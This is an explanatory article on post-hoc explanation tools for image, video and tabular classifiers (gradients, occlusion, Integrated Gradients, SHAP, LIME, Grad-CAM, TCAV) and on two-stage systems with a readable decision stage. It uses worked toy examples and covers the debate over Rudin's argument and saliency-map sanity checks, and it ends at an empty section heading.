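# Post-hoc explanations of image, video and tabular models, and their use with a transparent decision stage

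## What are post-hoc explanations and transparent decision stages?

A post-hoc explanation describes a machine-learning model's output using a separate procedure, applied after training, that leaves the model unchanged. Widely used tools include Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap over an image; LIME, which fits a small model to the original model's behavior around one input; and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features. A transparent decision stage is a final model whose whole computation a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few terms. Engineers sometimes put such a stage on top of a deep neural network, so that the network only supplies the numbers that the readable stage combines. People use both methods because a deep network can classify images, video and tables accurately without anyone being able to work out the reason for its output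 from its arithmetic.

### From an input to a class score

A classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 entries, three per pixel. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a neural network classifier as layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The last layer has one neuron per class. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be millions, until the scores fit the labelled examples.

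Each column in a table has a meaning that people know. A bank's columns might be income, debt and number of late payments, and if a model puts a large negative weight on late payments, a person can understand what that weight refers to. The pixel in row 40, column 112 of a video may show a blade in one frame and bare worktop in the next, so a weight on it has no stable meaning. People can still look at the whole image, which is why a heatmap over it makes sense to them. Deep features, the numbers that a network's later layers compute, have no names and can't be viewed as a picture. Montavon and colleagues count such abstract vector spaces among the domains that people cannot interpret.

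Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a column's name is not enough to interpret its weight in a linear model, because the weight's meaning also depends on which other columns are included. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the table also has columns for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

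### One prediction or the whole model, faithful or merely plausible

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes three terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Explanation covers many kinds of account, including similar past cases and statements of what would have changed the result. Attribution is a narrow kind of explanation that splits a single prediction into one number per input feature. A saliency map is a set of attributions shown as a heatmap.

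Attributions are local explanations because they concern one output. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the example of the partial dependence plot, a curve that relates one feature to the model's predictions across an entire dataset. For image networks, Montavon and colleagues describe a global method that searches for the input with the highest score for a class. If the only constraint is a penalty on large pixel values, the search tends to produce a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour. A single image cannot represent a class whose members look very different from one another, and this is part of their case for asking instead what in a given photograph led to its score.

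An explanation can look right but be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would follow the model more often when it is right and perform better, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore do not accept human approval or better user performance as evidence of faithfulness.

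A faithful explanation of a model can also mislead people about the world. Suppose a network recognises carrot-cutting by an orange chopping board that appears in every training clip of it. A heatmap that highlights the board is faithful, but anyone who took it as information about cutting carrots would be mistaken. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that there is always a gap between explaining the model and explaining the world. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures how the world produces those outcomes, so a claim about that needs other evidence, such as an experiment.

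### A network with a readable last step

Lipton distinguishes several senses of transparency, two of which matter for a decision stage. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. Simulatability depends on size, so Lipton denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently simulatable. A deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In current work on tables, for example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Decomposability rules out anonymous inputs, because a person can easily calculate a weighted sum of five unnamed deep features by hand and still learn little from it.

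A two-stage system tries to get around this by having the network produce a short list of meaningful numbers first. In symbols,

y = h(f(x)),

where x is the input, f is the feature extractor (the deep network that turns pixels or frames into a list of numbers), h is the transparent decision stage and y is the final score. It helps to write z = f(x) for the list that passes between them.

Suppose a camera above a kitchen worktop records a short clip x. The extractor f turns the clip into three scores between 0 and 1, one each for "knife visible", "carrot visible" and "chopping motion". These are concepts, properties with a human name that a network learns to score, and a system that decides from such scores alone is a concept bottleneck model. The decision stage h is the rule

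2·knife + 1·carrot + 3·motion − 3,

and the system reports "cutting a carrot" whenever the result is above zero. For one clip the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The three terms are then 1.8, 0.8 and 2.1, which add up to 4.7, and subtracting 3 leaves 1.7. The system reports carrot-cutting, with motion as the largest term.

A reader can also find a fault in this rule without running it on a clip. If knife and motion both score 1 and carrot scores 0, the result is 2, so the system reports carrot-cutting with no carrot in view. A readable rule can still be wrong, but someone reading it can notice the problem and change a weight.

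Researchers have built kitchen systems along these lines. In *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2023), Roy, Nourani and colleagues feed the labels that a deep network assigns to each frame of a cooking video into a probabilistic model that people can query. The probabilistic model represents how actions, objects and locations occur together and follow one another in time. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) describes an earlier kitchen-video system, in which a 22-layer network marks each of 28 labels as present or absent in each frame, ignoring the order of the frames. Unlike that network, the extractor in the invented example takes a clip as input, because a single frame cannot show chopping motion.

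The numbers in the middle can also measure similarity to training images, instead of concepts that someone named in advance. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of a prototype network, which compares each region of an image with stored patches from training images. The best match for each patch becomes a score, and a linear layer turns the scores into a class. A person reads a score as "this part resembles that patch", in place of the kitchen rule's "knife visible".

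### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for building models people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she uses "black box" for a model that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a trade secret, and "explanation" for a second model meant to replicate most of the first one's behaviour. Her central claim is that explanations "must be wrong." If the second model agreed with the black box completely, it would be the same model in a form people can read, and nobody would need the black box. So wherever a black box is needed, its explanation must differ from it somewhere.

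Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this, measuring a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, any program that computed the explanation would also compute the model, so it could not be shorter than the model's shortest program. An explanation that is simpler in this sense therefore differs from the model on at least one input. The theorem does not establish how many such inputs there are or whether they matter. No one can apply it directly to a given network either, because no general procedure computes the length of the shortest program.

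Rudin thinks the errors matter a good deal. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has no grounds for trusting it in any particular case. Even when the outputs agree, the explanation may use different features from the black box. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations". She also objects that saliency maps leave out what the network does with the region they highlight.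 She prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

For high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, she recommends using an interpretable model from the start. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the data come in meaningful columns. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She raises the possibility of banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

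One objection is that doctors owe their patients whichever tool gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* attributes this position to Watson and colleagues. Rudin's mandate applies only where an interpretable model performs just as well, so the two sides disagree about how often such a model exists. Such models are hard to find for images, where Rudin grants that deep learning has large advantages and that a sparse rule over pixels makes no sense. For images, she proposes the prototype network, which is a two-stage system.

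### What a partial explanation can still do

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to a readable model offered as a stand-in for the black box on all inputs. Many explanations have a narrower purpose. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) argues that an explanation need not capture a model's full behaviour, and lists questions it might answer instead, such as which patterns the model uses or what would change this prediction. An answer to one of those can be correct even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Rao's results also allow for this, because an explanation that covers only a region of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers them all and still be accurate within its region. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that any approximation will fail on some inputs, and conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for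 particular models and kinds of input, rather than ask whether it is faithful. Such measurement also weakens the 90% argument, which depends on not knowing which 10% of inputs the explanation gets wrong.

Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment and not the patient's lungs. She concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed this. A rough tool may be enough to answer a question as narrow as whether the score depends on the printed word.

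Hatherley and colleagues defend partial explanations by citing their effects on users. In one experiment, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to a changed input. They also report contrary results, including a study in which teams did worse with explanations than without. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the radiologists' gain shows that the maps were useful in that setting, but not whether they were faithful to the model. The prediction experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness, because people who can predict a model's outputs have learned something about the model.

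*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes post-hoc methods more mildly than Rudin does. It accepts that they can succeed in principle, but objects that nothing in ordinary training guarantees that they will. If that is right, researchers should test whether each tool's explanations are good enough for each question they use it to answer.

### Three places to apply a tool

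A post-hoc tool could explain any of three functions in a two-stage system. One is the extractor f, taken one concept at a time. In the kitchen example, the tool would show which pixels in which frames raised the knife score to 0.9. The extractor is as opaque as any other deep network, and Rudin's argument applies to it in full.

A tool such as SHAP can also be applied to the decision stage h, whose inputs are the three concept scores. It would divide the result among knife, carrot and motion. Rudin's argument does not apply here, because the rule is already written out and anyone can check the tool's output against it. For the same reason, it is not obvious what the tool adds to the terms 1.8, 0.8 and 2.1.

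The last is the whole system, h(f(x)), which takes in pixels and outputs the final 1.7. A heatmap for that output does not show the concepts. If it highlights the blade, that may be because the blade raised the knife score, because its movement raised the motion score, or both. A reader cannot tell which from the map alone.

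## How do the main post-hoc tools compute an explanation?

Two tools can produce different heatmaps for the same clip without either being wrong, because they measure different things. One may measure how the model's score for "knife" responds to a tiny change in each pixel, while another covers the blade with grey and records how far the score falls.

A model with only two inputs makes the differences easy to calculate. Suppose a building has two smoke detectors, whose readings x1 and x2 run from 0 (clear air) to 1 (thick smoke). They control an alarm with loudness

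f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2).

The alarm gets louder as the readings add up, but it cannot go above 1. Right now both detectors read 1 and the alarm is at full volume. The gradient and occlusion give each detector a contribution of 0, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each of them 0.5. All four answers are correct. (From here on, f stands for whatever model a tool explains, which may be a single extractor or a complete system.)

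### Features and what replaces them

A tool first divides the input into features, to which it then assigns numbers. In a table, the features are the columns. In an image, they can be single pixels, but people seldom care about one pixel, so some tools use superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. For video, *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses patches that extend through time as well as across the picture.

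Many tools then estimate what the model would predict without a feature. A network built for a fixed number of inputs cannot run on fewer, so the tool must replace the feature with something else. The replacement comes from a reference input, or set of inputs, called the baseline. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a photograph with a grey square. Zhou and colleagues later filled the square with random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Fong and Vedaldi blur parts of the image instead, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) describe in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For tables, SHAP takes values from other rows. To remove an applicant's income, it inserts the incomes of other applicants and averages the resulting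 predictions.

None of these replacements is neutral. A grey square has sharp edges that a network may respond to. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that a score may drop only because the network never saw anything like the altered image in training. Values borrowed from other rows can produce impossible combinations, such as a four-year-old with a mortgage.

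### The gradient

The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image networks. Close to a given photograph x₀, a network's score behaves roughly like a linear model:

f(x) ≈ w·x + c, where wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀.

One backward pass through the network computes every wᵢ. A colour photograph has three per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues draw the largest absolute value of the three. Their map shows which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most. The absolute value drops the sign, so increasing a pixel that is bright in the map may lower the score.

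A common variant multiplies each derivative by the input's current value. For a linear model, the products are the terms that the model adds up. The kitchen rule from the previous section has the gradient (2, 1, 3) for every clip, so multiplying it by a clip's concept scores gives the rule's three terms.

In the alarm example, the readings total 2, well past the point where the alarm reaches its maximum. A slight change in either reading doesn't change the alarm's output, so the gradient is (0, 0).

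### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop in the output:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

For an image, the tool slides a square across it, runs the network at each position and draws the drops in the score as a heatmap. The size of the square is a matter of judgement. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some parts of the image raised the score, and they suggest these parts may contain objects of other classes.

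If the first detector's reading falls to 0, the second still keeps the alarm at 1, and vice versa. Occlusion therefore also gives (0, 0), though for a different reason. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas occlusion makes a large change to one feature at a time. The two methods give different results if both detectors read 0.6. The total is then 1.2 and the gradient is still (0, 0), but removing one detector lowers the alarm from 1 to 0.6, so occlusion gives (0.4, 0.4).

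If a photograph shows two knives and either is enough for a high knife score, a square that covers only one of them may not change the score, while covering both would lower it. An occlusion value of zero means that the model could do without that feature when the rest of the input was unchanged.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues object to using the gradient as an attribution because it can be 0 even when a feature has changed the output. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. They require a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and a baseline (a reference input) differ only in that feature and give different outputs.

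Integrated Gradients meets this requirement by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

With a black baseline, the line is a series of copies of the photograph, brightening from black to normal. A computer approximates the integral by averaging over separate steps along this line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5% of the integral.

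For the alarm, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through points (α, α), where the readings total 2α. Each derivative is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 1 in each reading gives (0.5, 0.5). Each number is the amount of the alarm's rise that came through that detector as both readings increased together at a steady rate.

The attributions sum to 1, which is the alarm's output minus its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness. When the baseline is a set of inputs, the definition uses the average output over the set:

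sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

It also lets users check the arithmetic. If the attributions do not add up to the difference between the two scores, Sundararajan and colleagues advise taking more steps.

Lerma and Lucas later showed that Integrated Gradients is not complete for every function that the original proposition covered, as Bilodeau and colleagues note. Completeness can fail when the line runs along a crease in the function. For example, max(x1, x2), the larger of two readings, has no gradient where the readings are equal, and they are equal at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The alarm avoids this problem because the line crosses its crease at only one point.

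The original paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. It gives four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods.

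### SHAP

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat features as the members and a prediction as the earnings. SHAP starts with every feature at its baseline, switches the features to their real values one by one, and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages it over all orders.

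The alarm's two detectors can switch on in either order. Whichever switches on first raises the alarm from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5), the expected contribution of each detector if they switch on in random order.

For M features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here s is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average output when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

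Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same answer for the alarm example, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because x1 is the smaller value along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input, and therefore determines the output. SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

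Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. The theorem determines how to divide the output once v(S) is defined, but it doesn't specify what "missing" should mean.

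The two common definitions differ in how they fill in missing features. The marginal version takes values from other rows, regardless of the known features, while the conditional version uses only values that are likely given the known ones. Suppose the two detectors are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and a second alarm is connected only to the first detector, so f = x1. At (1, 1) the marginal version gives (0.5, 0), since changing x2 never affects this alarm. The conditional version gives (0.25, 0.25), because either reading is enough to predict that the alarm is on. The marginal version matches the wiring but relies on combinations that never happen, such as (0, 1). The conditional version avoids those combinations but gives credit to a detector the model doesn't use. Bilodeau and colleagues report that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, while the most common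 software uses the marginal version because it is easier to compute.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Twenty columns have 1,048,576 subsets, so software estimates the average from a sample. It draws a random order and a random background row, switches features to their real values in that order, and records how much the model's output changes when feature i switches. The average change over many repetitions is the estimate of φᵢ. Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 background rows and 500 sampled subsets in their experiments on tables.

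Images need even more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that following a single order of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network, so in practice tools block out groups of pixels together. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists faster versions for particular kinds of model: LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for models made of decision trees, and DeepSHAP for neural networks. A linear model with independent features needs no sampling, because the attribution of feature i is wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ).

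### How the baseline changes the answer

So far, the baseline for the alarm has been clear air at both detectors. Suppose instead that the first detector hangs above a stove and reads 0.5 on an ordinary day, or that it is broken and always reads 1. The present readings are still (1, 1), but the results differ:

| Baseline | Alarm on baseline | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
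| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.17, 0.33) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With the stove baseline, the alarm can rise by only 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the second detector twice as much credit as the first because its reading changes by twice as much. SHAP splits the credit evenly because whichever detector switches on first produces the whole rise. With the broken detector, the alarm is already at 1 on the baseline, so there is no change to divide.

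Unlike the gradient, occlusion uses a baseline, although this input doesn't show it. If both detectors read 0.6, however, occlusion gives (0.4, 0.4) against clear air but (0, 0) against a baseline of (0.5, 0.5).

Replacing a set of baselines with its average can also change the explanation. Suppose clear air and the broken detector each make up half of the baseline set. Averaging their Integrated Gradients results gives (0.25, 0.25). Using the average of the two baselines, (0.5, 0), instead gives (0.17, 0.33), as the table shows.

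Because Integrated Gradients includes the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, a black baseline gives every black pixel in a photograph an attribution of exactly zero. A black knife handle would stay dark on the heatmap even if the network relied on it heavily.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gets a score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the alteration. They accept both black images and random noise as baselines, and say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, but that reason concerns how the map looks. It is better to choose a baseline that matches the comparison the user has in mind. For example, a bank that wants to know why an applicant did worse than the average successful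 applicant should use successful applicants as the baseline.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how LIME builds its small local model for an image. It divides the photograph into superpixels and makes many copies, greying out a random selection of superpixels in each. It runs the network on every copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model g that predicts the network's score from which superpixels are present. In symbols, it looks for the g that minimises

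Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros for present and absent superpixels, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D from the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K superpixels in the linear model. They choose the K with Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. In 2016, explaining a prediction by a well-known image network took them about ten minutes.

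The result is the short linear rule that best imitates the model near this input. What counts as near depends on the width σ. For the alarm, there are four combinations of detectors switched on and off, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. Give weight 1 to the original, a to each copy with one detector off, and a² to the copy with both off, which is what the exponential formula produces if D² counts the detectors that are off. A least-squares fit with a constant term then gives each detector

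a / (1 + a).

When σ is very large, *a* is close to 1 and each detector gets an attribution of nearly 0.5, as with SHAP. When σ is very small, *a* is close to 0 and so are both attributions, as with occlusion. A user who hasn't checked the width σ doesn't know whether LIME's attributions are closer to those of SHAP or occlusion.

The fitted rule may not match the model even at the input being explained. With a = 1, its constant term is 0.25, so it predicts an alarm of 1.25 when the real value is 1. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as heuristic and derive weights that recover the Shapley value. Their method, Kernel SHAP, puts infinite weight on the copies with everything present and everything absent, so the linear model must match the original model exactly on both.

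LIME's explanations also vary because it generates the altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should account for the uncertainty in the fitting procedure. More copies reduce the sampling error but do not help if the linear model cannot express what the network does. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the label. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

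### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on an inner layer of a convolutional network, a type of image network that checks every position for the same small patterns. The layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly a pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, which detects the most complex patterns of any layer that still records location. In the networks they studied, this layer's maps are 14 by 14 cells.

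The tool computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ. It averages the gradients within each map to get one weight,

αₖ = average over cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏ,

and then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ).

Enlarging this grid to the size of the photograph gives a blurry heatmap. It shows where the image contains patterns that tend to raise the class score.

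For example, a network might have two maps of 2 by 2 cells, one that responds to pointed ears and one that responds to a dog's snout. It computes its "cat" score by subtracting the sum of the snout map from the sum of the ear map. Every gradient is therefore +1 in the ear map and −1 in the snout map, so these are also the two weights.

| Cell | Ear map (weight +1) | Snout map (weight −1) | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
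|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The cat score is 6 − 5 = 1. Before the ReLU, the weighted cells also total 1, so in this network they account for the whole score. The ReLU sets the −3 to zero, which raises the total to 4. Three cells are now blank. The bottom left contains neither pattern, the top right contains equal evidence for and against a cat, and the bottom right contains the strongest evidence against one. The heatmap therefore shows the ears but not why the score is so low.

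Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want to locate the class, and negative regions probably belong to something else in the picture. When they removed the ReLU, the error rate for drawing a box around the right object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that the ReLU helps to find objects, which is a different task from explaining a score. To show the evidence against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the example, this produces a map with 3 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere.

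The averaging step also loses information. If a pattern raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is zero and it does not appear in the explanation. This cannot happen in the example, where a pattern has the same effect on the score wherever it appears.

### Concept activation vectors

The tools so far assign numbers to parts of an input. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, instead tests how a concept such as "striped" relates to a whole class such as "zebra". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with one set of photographs that show the concept and another of random photographs. Some of their experiments used only 30 photographs from a search engine. They run both sets through the network, record the numbers at a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two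 sets apart. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept photographs.

For each zebra photograph they then compute

S = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer) · v,

which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the layer's numbers move towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Suppose the layer has two numbers and v = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with gradient (2, −1) has S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and one with gradient (1, −2) has S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. If these were the only zebra photographs, the TCAV score would be 0.5, even though the negative effect is larger. The score counts directions and ignores sizes. It also shares the gradient's limitation, since a photograph whose zebra score has levelled off has S = 0 and does not count as positive.

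Any two sets of photographs produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. This guards against meaningless vectors, but a vector can still be misnamed, because it represents whatever distinguishes the chosen photographs, which may not be what the user's word means. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits.

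### Completeness and two kinds of linearity

Integrated Gradients is complete when the function is smooth enough along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and SHAP is complete in general. For the alarm, the gradient and occlusion attributions add up to 0 instead of 1. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes completeness even when the weighted maps are complete.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. For the alarm, (1, 0) and (−3, 4) would also add up to 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* as one equation with as many unknowns as there are features. Researchers add further axioms to narrow the choice, but Wang and colleagues caution that these may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

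One of these axioms is linearity, a name that the literature uses for two different properties. Bilodeau and colleagues use it for splitting by feature. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each,

f(x) = f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + …,

then the attribution of x1 must be the same as if f₁ were the whole model. An alarm with loudness x1 + x2 and no maximum would be such a model. The real alarm is not, because the effect of one detector depends on the other. Bilodeau and colleagues combine this property with completeness to prove that attributions can be no better than guessing for some questions about how an output would change.

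Sundararajan and colleagues use "linearity" in a different sense, to mean that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models, a·f₁ + b·f₂, must be the same weighted sum of the attributions for f₁ and f₂. The two models may each use every feature in complicated ways.

Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties, but a method can have one without the other. The absolute gradients in Simonyan and colleagues' maps split by feature but do not respect weighted sums. For example, the models x and −x each have an absolute gradient of 1, but their sum is 0 everywhere, so its gradient is 0. Conditional SHAP respects weighted sums but does not split by feature, since it gave 0.25 to the second detector when the alarm was connected only to the first.

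The weighted-sum property applies to a two-stage system with a linear decision stage. If all the heatmaps use the same baseline, the Integrated Gradients heatmap for the final carrot-cutting score equals twice the knife heatmap, plus the carrot heatmap, plus three times the motion heatmap. The combined heatmap can therefore be calculated from the three separate ones, but they can't be recovered from it.

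## Do saliency maps show what an image model relies on?

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients produce a heatmap for any image network, even one with random weights. If a heatmap shows what a trained network relies on, it should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular tools this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some produced almost the same heatmap before and after the change.

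### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights in stages, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until every layer was random. At each stage they redrew the heatmap for the same image and compared it with the original one. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The others classified small pictures of digits or clothes.

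Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed at any stage. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which tends to give clean, attractive outlines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those outlines by a Grad-CAM heatmap. An engineer debugging a network with either method would have seen nearly the same picture if the network's predictions had been no better than chance.

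The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. The evidence for Grad-CAM is mixed, though. By one of their several measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM and the two failing tools were the three methods whose maps changed least on Inception v3.

In the Integrated Gradients map of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring their sign, also stayed similar to the original. But when the ranking included the sign, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

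The cause is the factor xᵢ − bᵢ in the formula for Integrated Gradients, which is the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. For example, on an image with two white digit pixels followed by two black background pixels, a trained network might have average gradients of (2, −3, 4, −1) and a random one (−3, 2, −1, 5). Multiplying by the brightness values (1, 1, 0, 0) gives attributions of (2, −3, 0, 0) and (−3, 2, 0, 0). Both digit pixels have opposite signs in the two networks, so each counts as evidence for the class in one network and against it in the other. A heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution still highlights the digit and leaves the background dark for both networks.

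In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Compared with the maps from a network trained on the correct labels, the gradient maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop's map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class. Integrated Gradients again kept the shape of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken its map for a legitimate one.

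An edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photograph without using any network, produced images that looked much like some of the saliency maps. A heatmap that neatly follows a bird's outline is therefore poor evidence that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

Failing these tests is a good reason not to use a saliency method for debugging, but passing them is little evidence that the method shows what the network relies on. A program that drew dots at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass because its picture would change whenever the weights did.

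### When a random network gives the right map

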